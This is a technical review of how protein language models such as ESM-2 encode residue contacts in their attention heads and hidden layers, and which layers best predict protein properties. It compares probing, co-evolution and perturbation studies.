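Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, explains that a mutation on one side of a contact often requires a compensating mutation on the other to preserve the fold. Suppose a positively charged residue at position 30 touches a negatively charged one at position 80, and their attraction stabilises the protein. A mutation that reverses only one charge weakens the fold, so it rarely survives unless the other charge reverses too. Over many generations, this process, called co-evolution, leaves most related proteins with either the original pair or the reversed one.

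A model can use the pattern to fill in masked residues. If the two pairs are equally common, a model that doesn't use position 80 can give the correct charge at position 30 a probability of only 50%, which is a loss of 1 bit. If 95% of the proteins follow the pattern, a model that uses position 80 can reduce the average loss to about 0.29 bits.

Biologists were using co-evolution to predict contacts long before protein language models existed. They align related sequences so that corresponding residues share a column, then fit a statistical model to the columns. A program called Gremlin fits one number for each combination of two positions and two amino acids. It chooses the numbers that maximise

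Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | all other residues),

where xᵢ is the residue at position i. Large numbers for a pair of positions suggest a contact. Fitting all pairs together helps because correlations can be indirect. If position 30 touches position 80 and position 80 touches position 120, positions 30 and 120 may also vary together without touching.

Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020) point out in *Transformer protein language models are unsupervised structure learners* that masked training generalises Gremlin's objective by hiding several residues at once. But Gremlin needs an alignment and a separate model for each protein family, whereas a single protein language model handles unaligned sequences from all families.

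### Attention weights on contacts and binding sites

Attention is a natural place to look for contacts, since each head assigns a weight to every pair of residues. Vig and colleagues compared these weights with known structures in five models. They calculated the share of a head's strong attention that falls on a property f:

p(f) = Σ f(i, j) · 1[αᵢⱼ > θ] / Σ 1[αᵢⱼ > θ]

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from residue i to residue j, and the sums cover all pairs in all proteins. The bracketed term is 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold θ, which was 0.3, and 0 otherwise. For contacts, f(i, j) is 1 if the two residues touch. For binding sites, it is 1 if residue j is in a binding site. If 2,000 of a head's weights exceed 0.3 and 900 of them link residues in contact, the share for contacts is 45%.

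The weights from each residue sum to one, so at most three of them can exceed 0.3, and the measure describes only the few strongest links from each residue. Vig and colleagues applied it to 5,000 proteins per dataset and left out heads with fewer than 100 weights above 0.3. The table gives the highest share any single head reached.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Training sequences | Contacts | Binding sites |
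|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TapeBert | 12 | 12 | 31 million | 44.7% | 48.2% |
| ProtBert | 30 | 16 | 216 million | 58.5% | 50.7% |
| ProtBert-BFD | 30 | 16 | 2.1 billion | 63.2% | 45.6% |
| ProtAlbert | 12 | 64 | 216 million | 55.7% | over 50% |
| ProtXLNet | 30 | 16 | 216 million | 44.5% | 15.1% |
| Background frequency | | | | 1.3% | 4.8% |

In all five models, the heads that matched contacts best were in the deepest layers. TapeBert's best head was in layer 12, its last. Heads that focused much of their attention on binding sites appeared in most layers, and ProtAlbert had 22 heads with more than half of their attention on these sites. Vig and colleagues suggest that binding sites attract attention because evolution conserves them, so they help to identify what kind of protein a sequence belongs to.

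To check whether these shares were due to chance, the researchers first tried two null models, one with random weights and one trained on shuffled sequences. Neither produced any attention weight above 0.3, so there was nothing to compare. They then took the real attention weights from each residue and shuffled them among the other residues. The best heads of the real models matched contacts and binding sites far better than the shuffled weights did.

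The shuffle rules out chance but not simpler explanations, because it also destroys any preference for a type of amino acid or a certain distance along the chain. In TapeBert, the sixth head of layer 11 directs about 48% of its strong attention to binding sites and 64% to residues that the cell chemically modifies after building the protein. Those modified residues make up only 0.8% of positions. But the head also directs 83% to cysteine, one of the rarest amino acids. If cysteines are common at binding sites and modified positions, a head that only picks out cysteine would score well on both. A stricter baseline would compare binding-site residues with other residues of the same type, much as control tasks for text check whether a probe relies on word identity.

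For 16 of the 20 amino acids, TapeBert had a head with more than a quarter of its strong attention on that one type. Amino acids that readily replace each other during evolution tended to receive attention from the same heads. The similarity of their attention patterns had a correlation of 0.73 with a standard table of substitution scores, compared with −0.02 after shuffling.

### Gradual in hidden states, late in attention

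Vig and colleagues also trained two kinds of linear probe to predict contacts from each layer of TapeBert. The hidden-state probe received the elementwise difference and product of two residues' vectors, joined into one vector. The attention probe received only the weights that the layer's 12 heads gave to the pair. They scored both probes by the precision of the L/5 most confident predictions, where L is the length of the protein. For a protein of 200 residues, this is the share of the top 40 pairs that are in contact.

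The hidden-state probe improved gradually over many layers, but most of the attention probe's contact information came from the last one or two. These results are compatible because information accumulates in the residual stream, while each layer computes its attention weights anew. A layer can therefore receive hidden states that contain much contact information even if none of its attention heads links residues that are in contact.

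The form of the probes may also contribute to the difference. Before the softmax, an attention weight depends on

qᵢ · kⱼ = hᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K hⱼ,

where W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys. This product can compare any dimension of one residue's vector with any dimension of the other's. Vig and colleagues' hidden-state probe only combines matching dimensions, so it could miss contact information that an attention head can use.

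Layer-by-layer probe scores for hidden states therefore do not show which layers link the residues in contact. Vig and colleagues describe all their analyses, including those of attention, as purely associative.

### A contact predictor from attention maps

Rao and colleagues combined the attention maps of all layers into a single contact predictor. Their main model was ESM-1b, the predecessor of ESM-2, with 33 layers of 20 heads each. Contacts have no direction, so they first made each map symmetric, for instance by adding the weight from i to j to the weight from j to i. Next they applied the average product correction, a standard step in co-evolution analysis:

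F′ᵢⱼ = Fᵢⱼ − Fᵢ Fⱼ / F

where Fᵢⱼ is the symmetric weight for a pair, Fᵢ and Fⱼ are the sums of the rows for the two residues, and F is the sum of the whole map. The correction removes the part of a weight that the two residues' overall levels of attention would explain. Take a map with a total of 60 and two pairs that both have a weight of 0.3. If the row sums of the first pair are 2 and 3, its corrected weight is 0.3 − 6/60 = 0.2. If those of the second pair are 6 and 5, its corrected weight is 0.3 − 30/60 = −0.2. The second pair's weight is low for two residues that receive so much attention from everywhere.

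The last step is a logistic regression on the corrected weights a of the pair, one for each head h in each layer m:

P(contact between i and j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − Σₘ Σₕ βₘₕ aₘₕ,ᵢⱼ))

The regression fits only 661 numbers, one weight per attention head and an offset. It penalises the sum of their absolute values, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Rao and colleagues fitted it on 20 proteins with known structures, used 20 more to choose settings such as the strength of the penalty, and tested it on 14,842 others.

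The table shows the precision of the L most confident predictions for long-range contacts, which are contacts between residues at least 24 positions apart in the sequence. These contacts are the most informative about the overall fold.

| Method | Proteins with known structure used for fitting | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gremlin, alignments from ESM-1b's training data | 0 | 31.3 |
| Gremlin, larger alignments | 0 | 39.3 |
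| ESM-1b, best head | 20 | 29.3 |
| ESM-1b, average of the ten best heads | 20 | 38.5 |
| ESM-1b, regression | 1 | 39.2 |
| ESM-1b, regression | 10 | 40.8 |
| ESM-1b, regression | 20 | 41.1 |
| ESM-1b, regression fitted to Gremlin's predictions | 0 | 39.9 |

A probe with so few weights and training proteins can hardly have learned to predict contacts by itself. With a single training protein, the result depended heavily on which one it was, but ten were enough for nearly the full score. In the strongest control, shown in the last row, the regression learned from contacts that Gremlin had predicted from alignments. Fitting therefore used no measured structures, yet precision fell by only 1.2 points.

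Contacts were much harder to learn from ESM-1b's hidden states than from its attention maps. On 15 especially difficult proteins, Rao and colleagues compared their regression on the attention maps with a bilinear probe, which had about 1.3 million weights, on the final layer's hidden states. With 20 training proteins each, the regression reached a precision of 18.6% and the bilinear probe 11.2%. With 14,257 training proteins, the bilinear probe reached 20.1%. The final hidden states therefore contain at least as much usable information about contacts as the attention maps, but a probe needs far more labelled data to extract it.

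Better language models also gave better contact maps. Long-range precision was 13.2% with the 6-layer version of ESM-1, 23.7% with 12 layers and 34.7% with 34 layers. During training, precision rose linearly as perplexity (a measure of the model's uncertainty about the hidden residues) fell. This would be expected if knowing the contacts helps a model predict those residues.

TapeBert reached only 11.2%, even though nearly half of one head's strong attention falls on contacts. Vig and colleagues count only attention weights above 0.3, however few there are, while Rao and colleagues require L predictions for every protein, so a head with a few strong weights on contacts can still produce a poor contact map.

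### Which layers have the contact heads

The regression for ESM-1b gave nonzero weight to 102 of the 660 heads. According to Rao and colleagues, the most important layers were 14 to 20 and 29 to 33, or roughly 42% to 61% and 88% to 100% of the model's depth. Contact information in ESM-1b's attention is therefore found in the middle layers as well as the last ones, whereas in TapeBert it was almost all in the last layers.

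Different heads were useful for predicting contacts at different distances along the chain. Rao and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each of four distance ranges and found 104 heads that were associated with contacts in only one range. One head had a strong positive association with contacts between near neighbours and a strong negative one with long-range contacts.

Regression weights are an imperfect guide to where a model encodes contacts. If two heads have similar attention maps, a penalty on the weights' absolute values may keep one head and drop the other almost arbitrarily. A head can also receive a large weight because it corrects the errors of other heads, even if it predicts contacts poorly by itself.

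In a study of ESM-2 and other models, Thorstenson scored each head separately on ten proteins and averaged the corrected maps of the best ones instead of fitting weights. In ESM-2 650M, which also has 33 layers, choosing heads only from layers 28 to 32 instead of the whole model lowered precision by about one point. Two other useful heads were in layers 26 and 27, so the heads that predict contacts well by themselves are mostly in the last quarter of the network. This can be consistent with the middle-layer weights in ESM-1b, since the regression can also give weight to heads that help only in combination.

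The same method failed on two ProGen2 models, which are autoregressive. The best head reached a precision of 0.193 in the larger model and 0.033 in the smaller, compared with 0.678 in ESM-2 650M, although the smaller ProGen2 model was tested on a different set of proteins. In an autoregressive model, the later of two residues in contact can still attend to the earlier one. But the model must predict the earlier residue before the later one is available, so it can use each contact in only one direction. Thorstenson cautions that the models also differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective.

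### From ESM-2 to a predicted structure

ESM-2 has a newer architecture than ESM-1b and consistently outperforms it at the same size, according to *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge*. The developers of ESM-2 also built ESMFold, which turns the model's internal representation of a sequence into a three-dimensional structure.

ESMFold uses the output of ESM-2 in place of the alignment that AlphaFold 2 requires. *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research* describes the next two stages: a folding trunk that processes this output and a structure module that produces atomic coordinates. Skipping the alignment makes ESMFold 10 to 100 times faster than AlphaFold 2, but somewhat less accurate.

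ESMFold's accuracy is weaker evidence about ESM-2 than Rao and colleagues' regression is about ESM-1b. ESMFold's folding trunk is a simplified version of AlphaFold 2's Evoformer, and *Structural Modeling of Nanobodies* reports that the trunk's training data included measured structures and about 13 million structures predicted by AlphaFold. A supervised network that large can learn much about folding by itself. Its results still depend on the language model, however. *AlphaFold2 in biomedical research* notes that ESMFold is less accurate for sequences on which ESM-2 has high perplexity.

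In May 2026, the research organisation Biohub (2026) released ESMC and ESMFold2, the successors to both models. Biohub says in Scientific American that ESMFold2 outperforms AlphaFold 3.

### Motif statistics or physics

Predicting a structure from one sequence looks like a solution to the physical problem of folding, because a real protein folds without consulting its relatives. But a language model could instead have stored co-evolution statistics from the many related sequences in its training data. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, tested three explanations of how ESM-2 predicts contacts:

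- It has learned the physics of folding.
- It stores a separate co-evolution model for each protein family and recognises which family a sequence belongs to.
- It stores statistics for pairs of short sequence motifs, which different families can share.

They argue that ESM-2 relies on motif pairs rather than physics. Their first argument is that ESM-2 does better on proteins with many relatives in the training data, although physical laws do not depend on how many relatives a protein has. This is evidence that ESM-2 relies on family statistics, but it doesn't rule out that the model has also learned general rules. Rao and colleagues found a similar dependence in ESM-1b, yet ESM-1b predicted long-range contacts better than Gremlin in families with fewer than 1,000 aligned sequences. Something it learned from other families must have helped, whether shared motifs or more general regularities.

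Zhang and colleagues' second argument comes from isoforms, alternative versions of a protein that a cell can make from the same gene. They collected 18 isoforms that lack part of a folded region. One is myoglobin, a muscle protein, without two of its helices. ESMFold predicted that the rest of the protein would keep nearly the same shape as in complete myoglobin, with an average deviation of 0.81 angstroms. This is physically implausible because removing the helices exposes water-repelling residues that they normally cover, so such a protein would more likely unfold.

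AlphaFold 2 made the same error, with a deviation of 0.49 angstroms, so the error is not specific to language models. ESMFold's error may come partly from its folding trunk, which learned from folded structures and so was unlikely to predict an unfolded chain. Zhang and colleagues also had no laboratory measurements of how these isoforms fold.

### Comparing ESM-2 with a co-evolution model

To examine ESM-2 without a folding trunk or fitted probe, Zhang and colleagues developed the categorical Jacobian. They replace the residue at position i with each of the 20 amino acids in turn and record how the model's output scores change at every position j:

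J(i, a, j, b) = score of b at j after placing a at i − score of b at j in the original sequence

For each pair of positions, the method produces a 20 × 20 table of changes. It reduces each table to one number by taking the square root of the sum of the squared entries, then applies the average product correction. It predicts a contact between two residues if changing one strongly alters the prediction for the other. For a linear co-evolution model, the same calculation returns exactly the model's pairwise parameters, so the ESM-2 results can be compared directly with them.

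On 1,431 proteins, the Jacobian of ESM-2 3B had an average precision of 0.80 for the L/2 most confident long-range contact predictions. A linear co-evolution model fitted to each family's alignment reached 0.67, and a supervised contact predictor on ESM-2 reached 0.87. The Jacobian's individual values for pairs of amino acids also resembled those of the linear model, and the resemblance grew with the size of ESM-2 up to 150 million parameters, then levelled off.

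These results are good evidence that ESM-2 contains co-evolution statistics. They do not rule out physical knowledge, because a model that encoded the physics of attraction between charges would also change its prediction at one position when the residue at the other changed.

### The unmasking test

Zhang and colleagues then tested how much of a sequence ESM-2 needs to predict a contact. They chose two segments of 11 residues that the supervised predictor had found to be in contact and masked the rest of the protein. They then revealed residues either outwards from the two segments or at random positions along the chain. Neighbouring residues should help most if ESM-2 relies on local motifs, but scattered residues should help about as much if it has to recognise the whole family.

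They measured how much of the original prediction returned:

recovery = Σ aᵢⱼ bᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢⱼ²

Here a is the contact probability ESM-2 predicts from the full sequence, and b is the probability it predicts from the partly masked sequence. A contact counted as recovered if the result exceeded 0.5. The measure compares these two predictions with each other, not with the true structure.

| Distance between segment centres | Pairs tested | Revealed residues next to each segment for half the pairs to recover |
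|---|---|---|
| 15 residues | 4,022 | about 16 |
| 50 to 100 residues | 1,273 | 22 |
| More than 100 residues | 304 | 30 |

In proteins of 200 to 600 residues, 82 visible residues were enough to recover the contact between even the most distant segments in half the cases. Revealing neighbours was about 2.5 to 3 times as effective as revealing random residues. Recovery was often abrupt. In a starch-binding protein, ESM-2 predicted no contact between two helices with 13 neighbours visible next to each, but recovered the contact completely with 14. Recovery jumped by more than 0.5 after a single added step in 64% to 82% of the pairs that recovered, depending on the distance between segments.

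Zhang and colleagues interpret the jumps as the model looking up a stored pair of motifs once it has enough of the sequence to recognise them. They add a rough calculation of storage. With 20,000 families of proteins 256 residues long, a full co-evolution model for each family would need

20,000 × (256 × 255 / 2) × 20² ≈ 261 billion numbers.

If each residue had only four important partners, about 4 billion parameters would be enough, which is close to the size beyond which ESM-2 models improve little. Sharing motifs between families would reduce the number further. The calculation makes it plausible that a model stores these statistics, but a network need not use one parameter for each.

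The unmasking test mainly helps distinguish whether ESM-2 relies on motif pairs or whole families, and even on that question it is not conclusive. A continuous stretch of sequence may identify a family better than the same number of scattered residues. In some cases ESM-2 also predicted contacts in parts of the protein that were still masked, which suggests it had recognised something larger than the visible segments. Zhang and colleagues accept that ESM-2 may have learned some complete folds, but conclude that it does not need the whole fold to predict a contact.

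The test provides less evidence about physics, because a physical model might also need neighbouring residues, which influence whether a segment forms a helix. The case against physics therefore rests mostly on the isoforms and the dependence on related sequences.

### Later evidence and the opposing view

Some of ESM-1b's errors also suggest that it relies on co-evolution. For a protein that works as a pair of identical chains, Rao and colleagues found that ESM-1b predicted contacts within a chain that exist only between the two chains. Co-evolution leaves the same trace in both cases, whereas a physical model of one chain folding alone would not be expected to predict these contacts. In a protein made of repeated units, ESM-1b predicted the same band of false contacts as Gremlin, a co-evolution method.

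Thorstenson tested how much contact prediction depends on similarity to the training data. He selected proteins whose structures appeared after ESM-2's training data was collected and removed any with a close match in a large sequence database. Of 553 candidates, 56 passed this filter and 29 formed the final test set. The categorical Jacobian of ESM-2 650M had a precision of 0.733 on 200 of Zhang and colleagues' proteins, but 0.369 on the new ones. The average of the ten best heads fell by about 0.30, to 0.459.

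The drop is an upper limit on the effect of memorisation, because the new proteins may also be harder. Only a few percent of randomly chosen pairs would be in contact, so ESM-2 clearly does better than chance on proteins without close relatives in its training data. But the filter compares only sequences, and the new proteins may share folds or short motifs with those it was trained on. The result is therefore equally consistent with Zhang and colleagues' explanation and with ESM-2 having more general knowledge of folding.

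*Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* accepts that protein models encode co-evolution. It develops a related perturbation test for RNA models and reports that memorisation affects common benchmarks. *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* argues that capturing which amino acids are likely in a given context, as protein models do, is not the same as inferring how a set of proteins evolved from one another.

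Biohub's view is closer to physics than that of Zhang and colleagues, though it does not respond to them directly. Biohub argues that evolution preserves proteins that work, so patterns in sequences from billions of years of evolution implicitly encode the physical rules that proteins follow. In its view, ESMC has learned these rules well enough to generate working proteins from scratch.

The two positions are partly compatible, since co-evolution exists because of physics. Statistics about which motifs fit together summarize physical interactions, and a model could use them to combine motifs into a new protein that works. The positions differ over cases without an evolutionary precedent, where a model that has learned physics should still be right but one that relies on stored statistics may fail. The truncated isoforms are such cases, so measuring their real structures would test the two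 positions more directly than another benchmark of natural proteins.

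## Which layers best predict protein properties and function

ESM-2 and similar models encode contacts between pairs of residues partly in their attention heads. Biologists often want to predict a property of the whole protein instead, such as its melting temperature or the reaction it catalyzes. They usually run the sequence through a model, average the last layer's residue vectors and train a small predictor on the average. Probes on every layer show that the last layer is often a poor choice for predicting whole-protein properties. For secondary structure, which is labeled residue by residue, it usually does almost as well as the best layer.

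### Thirteen models and fifteen tasks

Joeres and colleagues compared 13 models with 6 to 36 layers on 15 tasks. Nine models use context from both sides: five ESM-2 models, two from the newer ESMC family, ProtT5 and the related ProstT5. The other four, three ProGen2 models and ProtGPT2, are autoregressive. Twelve tasks have one label per protein and three have one per residue. Three models had no residue-level results, which left 186 combinations of model and task.

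The last layer gave the best score in 39 of the 186 (21%) with linear probes and in 30 (16%) with nearest-neighbour probes. With so many layers to choose from, the last would rarely come first even if all were equally good, so the size of the gap matters more. It varies greatly between tasks. These are the scores for ESM-2 650M:

| Task | Linear, best layer | Linear, last layer | Neighbours, best layer | Neighbours, last layer |
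|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescence, active or inactive | 0.815 | 0.435 | 0.621 | 0.511 |
| Fluorescence, intensity | 0.883 | 0.809 | 0.722 | 0.626 |
| Binding of mutants of one domain (GB1) | 0.718 | 0.706 | 0.879 | 0.813 |
| Stability, mostly designed miniproteins | 0.747 | −0.168 | 0.747 | 0.684 |
| Stability, mutants of 64 natural proteins | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.911 | 0.906 |
| Melting temperature | 0.761 | 0.761 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
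| Solubility | 0.413 | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.377 |
| Subcellular location, ten classes | 0.583 | 0.556 | 0.580 | 0.529 |
| Fold | 0.851 | 0.778 | 0.834 | 0.560 |
| Secondary structure, three classes | 0.780 | 0.776 | 0.753 | 0.736 |
| Residues that bind small molecules | 0.332 | 0.320 | 0.515 | 0.412 |

For fold and fluorescence, both probes do clearly worse on the last layer. The score of −0.168 for designed miniproteins probably reflects a failed fit, because the nearest-neighbour probe reached 0.684 on the same vectors.

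The drop can be large enough to reverse a comparison between models. ESM-2 8M predicts fold far better than ESMC 600M when both use their last layers (0.669 against 0.217 with linear probes), but worse when both use their best layers (0.707 against 0.843). Joeres and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models at the best layer of each.

Most scores for whole-protein tasks rise steeply over the first few layers, peak between 10% and 90% of the depth, and fall in the deepest layers. Scores for fluorescence and the stability of designed miniproteins peak early, while those for fold and solubility peak relatively late. Scores for residue-level tasks rise through almost the whole network, but with linear probes the last layer was best in only 8 of 30 cases, because many curves dip slightly at the end.

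Two labels from the same dataset tended to have similar profiles. The average correlation between profiles was 0.996 for three-class and eight-class secondary structure and 0.978 for membrane proteins and the ten cell compartments, but only 0.681 for the two fluorescence tasks. The labels in each pair are closely related, so the similarity does not prove that the choice of proteins affects the profile more than the choice of label does.

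Vig and colleagues described a progression in protein models from simple features in shallow layers to contacts and binding sites in deep ones, much like the pipeline account of BERT. Joeres and colleagues found no such fixed progression. Secondary structure is simpler than fold, yet its scores keep rising in later layers.

### Extra training moves the peak

The drop in performance in the late layers is consistent with a mismatch between the training objective and the task. Joeres and colleagues demonstrated this mismatch by training ESM-2 150M further on each of six protein tasks. The performance peaks moved towards the last layer with the architecture unchanged, so a mismatch is enough to produce the drop.

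Linear probes trained on each layer measured how well that layer supports the model's original training objective. For the ESM-2 models, the probes predicted hidden amino acids in 10,000 protein sequences with 15% of the residues masked. For ProGen2, they predicted the next residue after each sequence was cut at a random point. These probes kept improving in layers where whole-protein scores were falling.

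However, the further training covers only one model and does not explain the whole pattern. Fluorescence and fold both have one label per protein, unlike masked prediction, but one is predicted best from early layers and the other from late layers. Joeres and colleagues say the reason is still an open question.

Late layers seem to help most with proteins like those in the training data. For proteins from environmental samples with less than 30% sequence identity to the UniProt database, the error in predicting residues fell much less in the deeper layers than it did for known protein structures. But tests on artificial enzymes gave mixed results. Probes could hardly predict the activity of artificial lysozymes from any layer, while for artificial chorismate mutases they did about as well as for natural ones. The lysozyme dataset had only 190 sequences, so its result may reflect a lack of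 data.

No theory predicts the best layer, so users have to search for it. In tests with ESM-2, 15% of a dataset was enough to find a layer that reached at least 95% of the best score. PLMSommelier, the layer-selection software of Joeres and colleagues, therefore tests layers on only 15% of a dataset by default, then deletes the layers above the chosen one. The shortened models ran up to six times faster. But the smallest dataset in the study has about 12,000 proteins, so 15% of it is still about 1,800. Many laboratories have far fewer measurements, so their choice of layer will be noisier.

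### Intrinsic dimension and neighbours

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, proposed a way to choose a layer without any labels. They averaged the residue vectors of each protein and estimated the intrinsic dimension of each layer (the number of independent directions of variation). The estimate needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each protein to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the dimension is d and the vectors are spread evenly enough, the share of proteins whose ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds x is x⁻ᵈ. Over N proteins this gives the estimate

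d = N / Σᵢ ln μᵢ

In a space with many dimensions, a protein's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away. An average ln μ of 0.2 means a dimension of 5, and an average of 0.04 means 25.

In ESM-2, the dimension peaked in roughly the first third of the network. The peak value was about 20 in the 35M model, 25 in the 650M model and 32 in the 3B model. The dimension then fell to a long plateau between 5 and 7 in all three and rose again in the last layers. In copies of ESM-2 650M saved during training, the early peak formed first, and the plateau dropped mainly between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps.

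Valeriani and colleagues also measured how much each layer rearranges the proteins by comparing each protein's nearest neighbours in one layer with those in the next. In the first 40% of the layers, about half of the neighbours changed from each layer to the next. On the plateau, the larger models kept more than 90% of them, and the neighbours changed again in the last layers.

To connect this geometry with biology, Valeriani and colleagues calculated the share of a protein's ten nearest neighbours that belong to its superfamily, a group with a probable common ancestor. This share was highest in the layers after the peak in intrinsic dimension, where the dimension is low. They concluded that users can find the most meaningful layers by looking for low intrinsic dimension. On their account, the model expands the data, compresses it into abstract features, and then decodes these features to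 predict the hidden residues.

The later probing results support this account for superfamilies. With ESM-2 650M, Joeres and colleagues found a nearest-neighbour score for superfamily of 0.893 at the best layer and 0.605 at the last. But when they computed the same geometric measures for all their datasets, these did not predict which layer was most useful. For most datasets, the intrinsic dimension stayed below 10 in most layers, so it hardly distinguished one layer from another.

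The two findings are compatible. Ancestry is probably one of the main differences among varied natural proteins, so it strongly affects which proteins are neighbours. Fluorescence among mutants of a single protein may correspond to small changes in a few directions of the representation, which a probe can use but which hardly affect the overall geometry. In text models, layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted brain activity better, so a low dimension is not a general sign of good features either.

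### Tasks that gain from pretraining

All these results compare one layer with another, which leaves open how much the trained model contributes in the first place. Li, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Reuse and Scaling*, ran 370 experiments to find out. They trained linear probes on every layer of three transformers of the ESM family, with 43 to 650 million parameters, and three convolutional models of similar size, and they used three baselines:

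- The raw sequence in one-hot form, in which 20 numbers stand for each residue and only the number for its amino acid is 1.
- The same networks with random weights.
- The same networks with their trained weights shuffled, which preserves the typical size of the weights but destroys what the model has learned.

They expected performance on a task to improve with deeper layers, larger models and longer training if the task relies on what the model learned in pretraining. Of ten tasks, only the three secondary structure tasks showed this pattern. On five others, the pretrained models beat the baselines, but performance did not improve steadily with depth or training: melting temperature, subcellular location, two tests on mutants of the GB1 domain, and one on mutants of a virus shell protein. Nearly all the gain on these five came in the first three to five layers, even in models with more than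 30. Scores levelled off below those of fully retrained models, so higher scores were possible.

Pretraining brought no clear benefit on the last two tasks. For the virus protein, a probe trained on single mutants predicted multiple mutants no better with pretrained weights than with random ones. For GB1, a probe trained on about 400 single and double mutants predicted triple and quadruple mutants no better than one using the raw sequence. These comparisons used only the final layer, so an earlier layer might have shown a benefit.

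Better probe performance in larger models is also not, by itself, evidence of better features. Three of the five intermediate tasks improved with model size, but on two of those, random networks improved by a similar proportion. A larger network gives the probe more numbers to work with, even if the network has learned nothing.

The same caution applies to the results of Joeres and colleagues. From ESM-2 8M to 3B, the best linear score for GB1 rose from 0.580 to 0.786, while the nearest-neighbour score, which involves no fitted weights, rose only from 0.850 to 0.904. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that beyond a certain size, models become worse at predicting the effects of mutations from the probabilities they assign to sequences. That result concerns the final output, so it does not show that the intermediate vectors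 become worse too.

Li and colleagues found that predictions of melting temperature improve little after the first few layers, whereas Joeres and colleagues found that the last layer predicted it best in 8 of the 13 models they tested. Both results can hold if performance is nearly flat after the early layers, since even a small rise at the end would make the last layer the best.

### Enzymes and function retrieval

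Studies of enzymes mostly find the best layers shortly before the end of the network. *KinForm* (2025) predicts k_cat, the number of molecules that one enzyme can convert per second, and K_M, the concentration of those molecules at which the enzyme works at half its maximum speed. The study averaged the residue vectors of each layer, added a description of the molecule the enzyme acts on, and trained 940 sets of decision trees, one for each combination of layer, quantity and data split.

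In ESM-2, layer 26 was best for predicting k_cat and layer 30 for K_M, out of 34 including the embeddings. In ESMC, the best layer for k_cat came later than the best for K_M (layers 34 and 32, out of 36). In ProtT5, layer 19 of 24 was best for K_M. For k_cat, an intermediate ProtT5 layer was only marginally better than the last, so *KinForm* kept the last to make comparison with an earlier method easier.

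In *Leveraging Protein Language Model Embeddings for Catalytic Turnover Prediction of Adenylate Kinase*, Muir, Grosjean and Pinney (2025) used nonlinear probes to predict k_cat for 175 versions of a single enzyme from different organisms. Earlier layers did as well as the final one or worse. This differs only slightly from *KinForm*, where the gain over the last layer of ProtT5 was marginal, and a test on only 175 proteins could easily have missed a difference that small.

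Kinases are enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. According to Joeres and colleagues, Kumar and Jha (2025) predicted kinase function better from an average of the middle to final layers than from the final layer alone. Averaging avoids having to pick a single layer, and it can combine information that is clearest at different depths.

In *QProtFuse*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) mix layers differently depending on the question. Their system searches about 285,000 protein records for proteins with the same function as a new one, then passes the results to a text model that writes a description. They first tested each layer of ESM-2 650M by using it to rank the known proteins by similarity to a new one. A search scores 1 if the first result with exactly the right annotation is ranked first, 1/2 if it is ranked second, and so on down to the tenth. The table shows the average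 scores as percentages.

| Question about the protein | Best layer | Score, best layer | Score, average of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalytic activity | 17 | 17.46 | 16.89 |
| Domains and motifs | 15 | 21.40 | 20.45 |
| General function | 29 | 5.75 | 5.65 |
| Role, process and location | 30 | 12.66 | 12.82 |

The best layers range from 45% to 91% of model depth, but the average of all layers always scores within a point of the best layer. Pan and colleagues chose the best layers on the test data, so the real differences may be even smaller.

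Their system divides the 33 layers into seven groups and averages each group into a vector g. A small network reads the question q and assigns each group a weight α:

f = Σₖ αₖ(q) gₖ

A final network then transforms this mixture for the search. Choosing the weights for each question worked clearly better than using the same weights for every question when the system compared proteins with written annotations, but it made little difference when the system compared proteins with one another.

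The learned weights are a poor guide to which single layer best predicts a property. For questions about catalytic activity, the system gave the most weight to layers 1 to 5 and 26 to 29, although layer 17 was the best single layer. Early and late layers may complement each other, or the final network may be able to extract similar information from many different mixtures of layers.

### Labelled neurons

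Probes combine all the numbers in a hidden state. *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) instead describes what each neuron, a single number in a layer's output, responds to. The researchers ran 500,000 proteins through ESM-2 models with 8 million, 35 million and 3 billion parameters, and recorded which proteins activated each neuron most. A text model, GPT-4.1-nano, proposed several one-sentence descriptions of what those proteins had in common. Another model tried to predict the neuron's activation on new proteins from each description, and the researchers kept the description that gave the best predictions.

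They then searched the labels for nine keywords and counted the matches in each sixth of the network. Labels containing "charge", "hydrophobicity" or "instability" were most common in the early layers. Those containing "sheet", "alpha" or "beta" peaked slightly in the middle, and those containing "repair", "recombination" or "replication" were concentrated near the end. In the largest model, labels about function were spread over more of the network.

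This looks like the simple-to-complex progression that Joeres and colleagues did not find. But the labels show which proteins activate single neurons, not how well a whole layer predicts a property. A neuron labelled "DNA replication" may respond to one protein family that happens to have this role. The structural labels also depend partly on amino acid composition, because helix and sheet content was estimated by counting the amino acids that favour each shape. Nine keywords are too few to represent sequence, structure and function in general, so the ordering is suggestive at best.

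### Probes on fine-tuned models

*Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* appears to contradict the results on late layers. It compares full retraining with a method that stores the original weights in 4 bits each and trains only small added matrices. Nearest-neighbour probes on the retrained models generally did worst in the early layers and best in the middle and late ones. Late layers should do well in these models because the extra training prepares them for the task, but the original models also showed a broadly similar rise from early to later layers.

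The results differ partly because the studies make different comparisons. A score can rise from the early to the late layers and still fall at the end, as it does for fold in ESM-2 650M. The study also averaged its curves over six tasks, which could hide an early peak for fluorescence. Its probes needed one label per protein, so it replaced each residue's secondary structure with the most common class in the protein, which turned a residue-level task into a whole-protein one. Scores did not rise in the same way in ESMC, where the early layers did about as well as all the later ones except the last.

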